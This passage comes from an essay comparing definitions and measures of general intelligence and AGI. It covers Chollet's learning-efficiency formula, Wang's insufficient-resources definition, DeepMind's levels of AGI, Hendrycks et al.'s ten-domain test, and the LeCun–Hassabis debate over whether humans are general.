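A simpler idea is to measure intelligence in bits of optimisation per second. Richard Kennaway raised it in a comment on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *Measuring Optimization Power* but immediately rejected it, because speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent.

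A more recent measure, from *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025), avoids several of these problems. It divides the resources a random walk would use to reach a goal by the resources a biological system uses, and defines the system's intelligence as the base-10 logarithm of the result. Both amounts are in the same unit, so the unit cancels out. If we count tries on the lock, the informed solver scores 3 and the blind sampler scores 0. The person who wanted one switch up also scores 0, because they did no better than chance.

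Chis-Ciure and Levin applied their measure to models of cells crawling towards a chemical and of flatworms regrowing their heads after exposure to barium. Even under assumptions that should underestimate their efficiency, the organisms were between two hundred and a sextillion (10^21) times as efficient as random search. This will not reassure anyone who thinks goal-based definitions are too broad, but Chis-Ciure and Levin welcome it because they think cells and tissues really do solve problems. However, a score on one problem does not test whether the system meets the condition of succeeding at many kinds, and in their framework the observer defines the space of possible solutions.

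### Whether wealth makes an agent more intelligent

Hanson also asked what distinguished optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. The owner of the lock, for example, could pay a locksmith to open it. One reader suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that engineers designed. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits.

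Muehlhauser's formula divides by the resources an agent uses, so the locksmith's fee affects the result but money left in the bank does not. If the examiner counts only telephone calls, the owner has achieved 20 bits with one call and appears extremely intelligent. If the examiner also counts the fee, he must add money to calls and tries, which requires the common unit that Yudkowsky said he did not have.

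Another reply to *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed defining a resource as something that could serve several goals but that an agent cannot spend on one without losing it for the others. What counts as a resource then depends on what the agent wants. Someone who cared only about opening the lock would lose nothing by trying a million times. Efficiency makes sense for intermediate goals, because the agent can use what it saves for other goals, but not for everything the agent wants taken together. If this is right, efficiency is more a part of achieving many goals at once than a separate ingredient of intelligence.

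Legg and Hutter had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They called resource limits in a definition of intelligence either superfluous or wrong. If limited computing is a basic fact about the world, they argued, the definition does not need to include it. If it is not, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They still regarded efficiency as a key aim for engineers. Their point about more powerful computers is persuasive, but their claim that the definition need not include a basic limit fits their own formula badly, because the formula ranks AIXI highest and no computer could run AIXI.

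There is also a strong reason to keep the efficiency condition. Without it, a short piece of code that tries every possible program would count as a general intelligence. Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff showed how to build such a universal solver. Levin's version runs every program, gives shorter ones a larger share of the time, and checks their output. It eventually solves any problem for which some program can find a solution and a computer can check it. But a 20-bit program gets only about a millionth of the running time, so the solver takes about a million times as long as running that program directly. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) develops this theory for current AI, with a language model in place of the universal computer, and looks for algorithms that trade computing for generality. It treats efficiency on unseen problems as the goal.

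### What counts as a domain

Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, to explain what it means to cross domains. AlphaGo could influence the game only through legal moves. A general AI with the same goal might learn that people play worse when tired, and telephone Lee in the middle of the night. For that plan to work, an agent has to understand phones, sleep and human psychology as well as Go. A domain, then, is roughly a part of the world with its own causes and effects for the agent to learn.

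The boundaries between domains are much less clear. Someone who had never thought about how driving works might count blue cars and red cars as two domains, even though driving either takes almost exactly the same skills. Yudkowsky's harder example is an ancient Greek who compares a ship's captain with a smith. Their trades look unrelated, but both involve breaking a plan into steps and correcting movements as errors appear. He thinks people tend to underestimate this kind of overlap. If so, counting domains requires a theory of what different tasks have in common, which is roughly what the definition was supposed to help researchers find.

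"Cross-domain" cannot mean every domain either. Suppose someone picks a long random string and publishes only its hash, a value that is easy to compute from the string but, if the method is secure, practically impossible to reverse. A trivial program with the string stored inside it can output the string, but no general reasoner that fits in the physical universe could work it out from the hash. So the definition has to specify which domains count. Toby asked Yudkowsky which ones he had in mind and judged the proposal "no more precise than Legg and Hutter's definition". On this point it is less precise, since Legg and Hutter specify their weights.

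Muehlhauser suggested weighting goals and environments by their relevance to "our concerns". People care more whether AI can do science than whether it can paint abstract art, and more about its success in the solar system than inside a black hole. These weights explicitly reflect human priorities, which fits poorly with Yudkowsky's aim of a definition that is not centred on humans. But they suit MIRI's purpose of asking whether AI would perform well enough to replace human workers or improve itself.

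The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think no list of tasks is neutral. If one model rates a system's general intelligence at 3.56, they argue, another model that is about equally plausible will give a very different figure. They say that trying to escape human bias by sorting and weighting all tasks is either hopeless or bound to produce arbitrary composites. But they still describe general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, and they agree that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Their argument weakens the case for a single score much more than it weakens a rough comparison between Deep Blue and a person, because the person would count as more general on nearly every reasonable list.

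### Generality without a formal theory

Muehlhauser admitted that the definition was imprecise and defended it by analogy with self-driving cars. People have used the term "self-driving car" vaguely since the 1930s, without settling whether it includes a car guided by a buried cable, but the vagueness did not seem to hold engineers back. The analogy is only partly reassuring. As he noted, the engineers had exact measures, such as accident rates and the share of a journey a car could drive unaided. AI researchers also had many exact measures, but he thought it was difficult to know how much progress on any of them contributed to general intelligence.

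Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, defend the concept of general intelligence in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that humans fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales in machines of their own design, although their ancestors never faced an engineering problem much harder than making a spear. They add that generality comes in degrees. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo set new records in chess and also excelled at Atari video games, which makes it more general than Deep Blue, but it could not fetch milk from a shop.

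Yudkowsky and Soares write that "There isn't yet a mature formal theory of 'generality.'" They can say loosely that a more general intelligence predicts and steers in a wider range of environments, but they can't formalise this because they have no way of quantifying environments and challenges. The loose version is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition of 2007 and contains no condition on resources. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are unsatisfied with it. In the meantime, they recommend judging generality by how much a system can learn instead of how much it knows. Similarly, a newcomer who studies a map of the town will cope better with an unfamiliar journey than one who has memorised a few routes.

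## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, makes the most detailed case for judging systems by how well they learn. Chollet takes "achieve goals" in Legg and Hutter's definition to concern skill at particular tasks, and "in a wide range of environments" to concern adapting to new tasks. He thinks AI researchers have mostly measured skill, even when they wanted adaptability. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and treats skill as only the product of that process.

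### How developers can buy skill

A person's skill at something like chess is good evidence of intelligence because they must have learned it, using abilities that would also have helped with other things. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed the abilities people were known to use in chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue won without these abilities, and by Chollet's account its victory taught researchers very little about human thought.

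Developers can give a machine skill without general ability, for example by building in the knowledge a task requires. Chollet considers a program written this way to answer IQ questions no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

The other way is to supply more data. A program could store millions of situations, each with a good action, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries it could master any video game that allows unlimited practice, yet it would be no better at handling anything unlike its entries. Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

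A longer list of tasks does not solve this problem if the developers know the list in advance, because they can train or program a system for each task separately. This directly challenges goal-based definitions, which rely on the range of environments to exclude narrow systems.

### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet ranks systems by how far they can generalise beyond what they have already encountered. A tic-tac-toe program that has worked through every possible game does not generalise at all, because no game is new to it. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar kind, as when a program trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs sorts new ones correctly. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's creators did not foresee. A robot that could enter any kitchen and make a cup of coffee would show broad generalisation.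 Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans, and possibly some other species, had reached this level.

The developer's experience matters as well as the system's. A photograph may be new to a program with hand-written rules even though the program's developer has studied hundreds like it. Chollet therefore wants to test systems on situations that are new to both the system and its developer, and he calls success in such situations "developer-aware generalisation".

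### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

The formula separates a learning system from the program it produces for a task. During training, the system meets a series of situations, receives feedback and keeps revising the program. The examiner then freezes the program and runs it in new situations, where its average score is its skill. Skill is therefore a property of the program, and intelligence is a property of the system that produced it. In outline, each task contributes

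value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average contribution over a chosen set of tasks, called the scope. In the main version of the formula, "skill" is a fixed level that someone has decided is good enough, and "value" is how much reaching that level matters. A system that reaches it in only half of its possible training runs gets roughly half the contribution.

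The other three quantities use Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that does well enough in the new situations, and K(S) its length in bits. K(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given x as input.

Priors are the share of S that the system already contains before training:

priors = (K(S) − K(S | starting system)) ÷ K(S)

If S is 1,000 bits long and the starting system lacks 800 of them, its priors are 0.2. Only relevant knowledge counts, so storing a cookbook in a chess program would hardly change its priors for chess.

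Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training. At each step, Chollet counts the missing bits of S that the new data would supply to a system that used it perfectly. He adds up these counts and divides by K(S). Data the system has already absorbed adds nothing, but data it failed to absorb counts again when repeated. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a course and a slow learner needs a hundred, the measure counts only ten steps for the fast learner, even if it completes the course, and all hundred for the slow one.

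Generalisation difficulty is the share of S that is still missing when one has both the starting system and T, the shortest program that does as well as possible in training:

generalisation difficulty = K(S | T, starting system) ÷ K(S)

Generalization difficulty is zero if the simplest behaviour that worked in training also works afterwards. Chollet gives the example of points on a line, where the point at −0.75 is labelled False and the point at 0.15 is labelled True. A very short rule that labels all positive numbers True and all others False fits both points. If the next point is −0.1 and its label is True, this rule fails, but a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

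He concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than the shortest summary of the past. That is in tension with Legg and Hutter's reliance on Occam's razor, but the example shows only that the shortest rule can fail. If the label at −0.1 had been False, the shortest rule would have been right and the longer program wrong.

### Twenty tries or twenty million

Suppose two systems play ten games that neither they nor their developers have seen before. Both reach the same score, one after 20 tries at each game and the other after 20 million. A goal-based test that measures only final scores ranks them equal.

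To apply Chollet's measure, we have to convert tries into information, which we can do with invented numbers. For each game, S is 1,000 bits long, and both systems start with 200 of them. Each try contains 40 bits that the system still lacks. The fast system learns all 40, so it has the remaining 800 after 20 tries. Divided by the length of S, its priors are 0.2 and its experience is 0.8, which add up to 1. The slow system learns almost nothing from each try, so nearly the same 40 bits count again on the next one. Over 20 million tries, that comes to about 800 million bits, or an experience of 800,000. If everything else is equal, the fast system scores about 800,000 times as high. The gap may be even larger, because 20 million tries probably include more of the situations that come up afterwards, which would reduce the slow system's generalisation difficulty.

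Another system's developers obtained the games in advance and built in complete solutions. It plays perfectly from the start, but its priors are 1 and its generalisation difficulty is 0, so its score is 0.

The formula also has a drawback, because tries that offer no relevant information add nothing to a system's measured experience. If the slow system had spent nearly all of its 20 million tries pressing a useless button and then learned quickly from the few informative ones, it would score about as well as the fast system. Chollet did not want to penalise systems for noisy training. But a system's own actions partly determine what it gets to see, and knowing what to try is surely part of learning well.

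### What goal-based definitions already reward

Legg and Hutter's formula gives the fast and slow systems different scores because it counts reward from the first round. Legg and Hutter had considered the speed of learning when discussing the psychologist H. Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", which raises the question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They argue that handling a difficult problem immediately reflects experience, while handling it in the very long run may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. They conclude that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows, which is very close to Chollet's informal definition.

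But how much a system gains by learning faster depends on when each game offers its rewards. Suppose a game offers the same reward in each of 40 million rounds, and neither system collects any until it has mastered the game. The fast system collects almost all of the total and the slow one collects half. If the game lasts 2 billion rounds, the slow system collects 99%. If the reward halves after every round, only about a millionth of the total is left after round 20, so even the fast system gains almost nothing by mastering the game.

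In all these games, the system with built-in solutions does best. Υ gives a high score to an agent that learns quickly, but at least as high a score to one that doesn't need to learn. Leike and Hutter's agent that has memorised AIXI's early choices is an extreme case, since it never learns anything. Legg and Hutter accept such results, as they did with the giant look-up table, because they care only about what an agent can do.

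Many users, such as someone who needs a contract translated, have little reason to care how many documents a system read in training. Chollet himself calls performance a perfectly appropriate measure when people want nothing from the system beyond the specified task. Learning efficiency matters when people want a system for tasks that nobody has specified yet. Past success is then much better evidence that the system will handle new tasks if it learned its skills efficiently than if its developers supplied them.

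This makes learning efficiency a good guide to how a system will cope with novelty, but it doesn't show that intelligence is only learning efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. That seems right, since a retired surgeon who learns more slowly than she used to has not lost the intelligence in her existing judgement.

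### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

The computer scientist Pei Wang moves further away from judging intelligence by success. Since 1995 he has defined it as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while "operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no procedure that is sure to solve its problem, and resources are insufficient when it lacks the time or memory to run such a procedure.

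Wang expects an intelligent system to work under these conditions routinely. It must be finite and manage limited memory and speed. It must work in real time, because new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It must be open to tasks and information of any content, including information that contradicts its existing beliefs.

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean a single system's use of past experience to prepare for the future within its lifetime. This excludes natural selection, which changes species over generations. An attempt to adapt counts as adaptation even if it fails. In the Two Coins Game, a player who keeps a tally of how loaded coins land and switches to guessing two heads is adapting, even if somebody then swaps in fair coins and the switch loses money. Always guessing one head is not adaptation, even when the coins are fair and that is the best guess.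 Wang treats fixed abilities, such as an animal's instincts or a computer's ordinary calculations, as the opposite of intelligence, but he accepts that they are often simpler and more efficient in a stable environment.

His main argument against defining intelligence by capability is that a list of solvable problems does not explain why those problems need intelligence and others, such as sorting, do not. If the list is limited to problems only humans can solve, a problem drops off as soon as a machine solves it. He adds that people do not usually call it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility, even if the answer is perfect. AIXI does essentially that, with unlimited computing power.

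Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition and does not call it wrong, but he thinks it describes something different from his own. One of his objections is unconvincing. He writes that in their framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. The rule that determines the environment's responses is fixed, but the responses depend on the whole history of actions, so one action can affect everything the agent meets afterwards.

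Wang's own definition does not rank the system that needed 20 tries above the one that needed 20 million. Both adapted, although the slow one might have missed a deadline. Wang says that intelligence comes in degrees and that a definition should help people determine them, but his contains no scale. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2020) complains that Wang's definition covers only intelligence, not AI, and that it is really a theory of what intelligence is.

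### Experts who never run short

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Wang that coping with missing knowledge is a key sign of intelligence and that success alone is not enough. A nematode worm, for example, can thrive by simple means if its goals are simple and its environment is stable. But Crosby and Shevlin think Wang's definition may leave out two kinds of intelligent system.

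Crosby and Shevlin call one kind of agent "Resilient Experts", which have so much knowledge and so many backup methods that they never run short. Honeybees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on overcast days and a running record of their own movements. The other kind, "Fragile Geniuses", do something remarkable but cope badly with shortage and uncertainty. Crosby and Shevlin imagine a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but cannot reliably get fed or dressed. They think most modern people are Fragile Geniuses too, because few could find food or build a shelter without their culture. They would keep insufficiency as the unifying idea but give more weight to the complexity of tasks and the ability to solve them.

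The composer is a weak counterexample because no known procedure produces a great symphony, so anyone who writes one is working with insufficient knowledge in Wang's sense. The bee is a harder case for him. Wang had allowed that an intelligent system may have all it needs for some simple tasks, but not for its situation as a whole. Crosby and Shevlin reply that an expert could have all they need in every domain and still be intelligent.

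Any innate parts of the bee's navigation would also count for little under Chollet's measure, but would count in full under a goal-based one. Anyone who regards the bee's navigation as intelligent therefore has a reason to define intelligence at least partly by results.

### Choosing the tasks

A measure of learning, like a measure of skill, depends on how tasks are weighted. Chollet's formula averages over a scope of tasks, and he calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". If one system learns picture puzzles more efficiently and another learns word games more efficiently, their ranking depends on how much each kind of task counts, as it did for the coin players.

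Chollet acknowledges this dependence and rejects Legg and Hutter's search for a single absolute scale. He argues that even human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions and, with more trouble, in three, but not in four. He therefore proposes limiting the scope to tasks relevant to humans, since these are the only ones that people can meaningfully assess at present.

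His formula requires more choices than Υ does. It needs a reference machine because it uses Kolmogorov complexity. It also needs a set of tasks, a value for each task and a level of skill that counts as good enough. If one system quickly becomes mediocre and another slowly becomes expert, the choice of level can decide which ranks higher. Chollet recommends comparing systems only at a level they can all reach. He also gives a version that uses the highest level each system can reach, but he thinks a fixed level is more useful in most cases.

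Despite these choices, the measure keeps its main advantage. For any agreed set of new games, it can distinguish a fast learner from a slow one, and both from a system with the answers built in. But in practice examiners cannot calculate the score, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and Chollet concedes that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge is generally impractical. He recommends comparing systems with similar priors, stating what those priors are, and using tasks that are new to the systems and their developers. He designed his ARC benchmark on these principles.

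That advice requires separating knowledge from the ability to learn. Chollet wants examiners to control for knowledge about the world but not for built-in learning strategies, because he thinks those strategies "are intelligence". He admits that the boundary is subjective, since knowledge also makes learning easier. For example, a system that has studied thousands of proofs may pick up a new branch of mathematics after a few examples. One examiner could attribute this to its prior knowledge and another to its intelligence. This is a more serious problem for Chollet than the choice of tasks, because his measure was meant to separate knowledge from intelligence.

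## Taking human abilities as the standard of generality

Legg and Hutter wanted to compare dogs, flies and chatbots on one scale. Most companies that build AI would rather know how close their systems are to human abilities. Their definitions, which they usually present as definitions of AGI, still require success at many kinds of task but replace "a wide range of environments" with what people can do, or with what people are paid to do. Legg has also moved in this direction and co-wrote two of the main proposals, both from Google DeepMind.

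### Work that people are paid to do

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the labour market determines which tasks count, and it already puts a price on thousands of them. The definition also sets a threshold for AGI, whereas Legg and Hutter's only provides a scale for measuring intelligence.

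In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) see the appeal of economic value as a measure, and they approve of a definition that ignores how a machine does its work. But they point out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. They also object that a system would have to be in use before it produced any economic value, and legal or ethical barriers might keep a machine from doing a job it is able to do. They would judge the machine by its ability alone.

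A financial standard can also count narrow technologies as general. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered counting any AI that can generate $100 billion in profit as AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Definition of AGI* that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions.

The word "most" is another difficulty. In an economy with only two occupations, drafting documents might account for 60% of wages and 30% of working hours, and nursing for the rest. A program that outperforms people only at drafting would pass the test if the examiner counted wages but fail if the examiner counted hours. Automation also changes wages. Firms once paid rooms full of clerks to do arithmetic, and now hardly anyone earns a living that way. If the same happened to drafting, the program could drop below the threshold without getting any worse. An examiner could prevent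 this by using wages from a set past date, but the charter does not name one.

OpenAI has since emphasized the term less. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) contrasts the charter with newer principles that focus more on the present.

### Grading breadth and skill separately

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions and related ideas. One was Legg's description of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They thought this description didn't specify which tasks or which people. Another was Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI because they could discuss so many topics and attempt so many tasks. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth was essential but thought it was not enough, because a model can write code and do mathematics but often get them wrong.

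They therefore grade skill and breadth separately. They grade skill by comparing a system with people. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so an examiner would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. For breadth, a system is either narrow, meaning that it handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, or general, meaning that it handles "a wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills.

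Under this scheme, Deep Blue and AlphaFold are both narrow systems. Deep Blue is rated Virtuoso, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than the world's top scientists, is rated Superhuman. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because they were Competent at short essays and simple coding but weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics. Unlike a single number such as Υ, the scheme can show the full strength of Deep Blue's chess without suggesting that it can do anything else.

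Probably no human would qualify as "Competent AGI", because it requires the skill of a typical practitioner at most cognitive tasks, and a typical translator does not also have the skills of a typical programmer, accountant and radiologist. Morris and colleagues put OpenAI's threshold for AGI even higher, at the Virtuoso level.

The definition of a general system again uses the words "wide range", and Morris and colleagues say they have not settled which tasks belong to it or how many a system must master. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people also perform unevenly and are still generally intelligent. They say an examiner only has to find several tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot to show that the system is not AGI at some level. Showing that it is AGI would require it to pass most of a test to which examiners keep adding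 new tasks. They think any remaining failures would eventually be too odd to matter.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) kept the idea of levels but wanted more of them. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

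### Testing for a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues go furthest in specifying the tasks. They define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by analysing how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The list has ten domains, each worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

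| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
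| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React to a signal; read and write quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

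The models did best where they could draw on large amounts of training data and worst at retaining anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues did not score later models such as Astra. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026).

The total depends heavily on the weights. Leaving out long-term memory storage raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 63%. Giving that domain 40% of the weight and dividing the rest equally among the other nine lowers the score to 38%. Hendrycks and colleagues call their equal weights one of many possible choices and recommend publishing each domain's score along with the total. They point out that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia that severely limits what it can do.

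They deliberately left out physical skills, which they see as testing the quality of a machine's body, and specialised knowledge that is valuable mainly at work. They also describe the tasks in words, with examples, instead of fixing a set of questions, so anyone can test a system on fresh questions if its developer has trained it on the old ones. This makes scores somewhat less exact, because two graders may reach different totals.

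Aguilera Briones rates this kind of definition highly because it draws on a century of test construction and states precisely whom it compares machines with. He finds one important ambiguity, which is that it does not specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. The comparison with a well-educated adult is also less literal than it looks, because Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which a degree does not guarantee.

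### What the human standard gains and loses

These definitions are much easier to apply than Legg and Hutter's. An examiner can give people and machines the same tasks and compare the results, whereas Legg and Hutter could not place humans on their own scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a comparison might work across ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Examiners would give private tasks for each faculty to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report the percentage of people that the system outperforms in each faculty, with no overall total.

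Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample, which is easy to misread because it is true only of each faculty taken separately. If people's scores in different faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be below the median in all ten (½ multiplied by itself ten times). People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the actual share would be larger, but still well short of half. Burnell and colleagues also say that good tests are lacking for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

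Using human abilities as the standard makes the definition more exact but narrows its scope. A list of human abilities leaves out a bat's echolocation. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some AI systems can already perceive the world through lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and that their list does not include this. Percentiles also cannot distinguish between systems that outperform every human. If one chess program barely beats the best human player and another beats the first program in every game, both outperform 100% of people. The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", though it is less arbitrary for someone who wants to know whether a machine could take over a person's work.

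### Whether humans are general

Using people as the standard of generality makes sense only if people are general. On a podcast in late 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued that they are not. People use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, he said, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only appears general to those who have it. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers his remarks and the public quarrel that followed. In February 2026, he and three co-authors set out the argument more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), where they distinguish two reasons for calling humans general.

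One reason to take human abilities as the standard of generality is that an average educated adult can do many different things, such as plan, walk, reason abstractly and make sense of a scene. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that evolution shaped people to survive in the physical world, which required these skills. The range looks much less impressive if the same adult has to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven.

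The other reason is that people can specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues use the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. He shows how far a human can adapt to chess, yet writing a program that plays much better is not particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun attributes human weakness at chess to the brain's limited memory, which cannot hold enough of the possible continuations of a game.

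The example shows that people have limits even at tasks they practise intensively, but not that their range is narrow compared with that of any other known system. The chess program that beats Carlsen, for example, cannot discuss the game.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis wrote that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he called brains "extremely general" because their architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as approximate versions of the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any computation. He also thought it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and play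 it as well as Carlsen does.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general in either sense. They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, and they think it would not matter much if it were. A real person has finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. For example, a person trying to match a chess program by hand would need almost two years to check a million positions, even at one a minute without sleep.

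Their answer is good, because Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, so it could run a program that learns, but someone still has to find the program. Levin's universal solver is about as general in theory, but far too slow to be of much use.

Goldfeder and colleagues' standard is too hard to meet, however. They argue that humans can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. But a rule that answers yes or no to every string of 40 binary digits must specify about 1.1 trillion answers, so a computer with a trillion bits of memory could store only a vanishing fraction of such rules. Every machine that anyone could build has the same limit at some input size, so nothing can be general by this standard, and the word becomes useless for comparing Carlsen with Deep Blue.

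There is little disagreement on that comparison. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that human intelligence is universal, and they accept that unaided people cannot match the best chess programs, at least within a game's time limits. They still consider people immensely more general than Deep Blue. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

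### Whether tools count

Much of the remaining dispute depends on what counts as a human ability. Goldfeder and colleagues judge Carlsen by what he can do at the board with his brain alone, while Yudkowsky and Soares judge humanity by what it can do with aircraft and submarines. Exchanging these rules changes the conclusions. People fly worse than falcons and dive less deep than sperm whales without equipment, but they can write computer programs that play better chess than Carlsen. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the ease of writing such programs as evidence against human ability, even though writing them is a human ability. The paper also cites echolocation as a skill people lack, although people have built sonar.

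Counting tools also makes it unclear who deserves the credit. Hassabis gives the Boeing 747 as an example of what human brains can achieve, but thousands of engineers designed it, using knowledge that others had accumulated over centuries. Carlsen has to choose his moves alone, in a few hours, so comparing the 747 with his chess means comparing the work of a civilisation with that of one person.

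It also matters whether the agent made the tool. Someone who copies moves from a chess program shows no talent for chess and little generality. The people who wrote the program show considerable ingenuity and range, since nothing in their evolutionary past prepared them for programming. A sensible rule would credit agents with the tools they can devise, or learn to use on unfamiliar problems, but not with a ready-made solution handed to them for the test. By that rule, people are far more general than falcons, and borrowing a chess program doesn't make Carlsen more general. The rule is hard to apply strictly, because nearly all toolmakers build on other people's tools.

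The same question comes up when people test AI, and the human-based definitions differ on it. Suppose a system answers history questions by searching the internet. OpenAI's charter does not mention tools, and an employer who wanted correct answers would probably not object. Hendrycks and colleagues would object, because they call reliance on search a "capability contortion", a workaround that uses a strength to hide a weakness, in this case the model's unreliable recall and inability to store new experiences.

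Burnell and colleagues agree that such a test would measure searching and not memory. But they would generally test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how a system works, its parts may be inseparable, and users will use it with its tools. The drawback is that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues compare this to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being given a calculator. At a minimum, they want the people in the comparison to have the same tools as the machine.

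Morris and colleagues would set the human standard case by case, according to what people would otherwise use. They would compare a self-driving car, for example, with a driver who has modern safety technology. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to allow the car on the road, but it means the standard rises whenever people get better tools, so a car that passed one year might fail the next.

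### Whether "anything important" is clearer than "a wide range"

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a different goal. They sort existing definitions by whether an AI must already be able to do tasks or be able to learn them, and by the scope of those tasks. The scope may be anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They require a definition to be feasible, so that a system could meet it at least in theory, and consistent, so that it really is general if it claims to be. It must also be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

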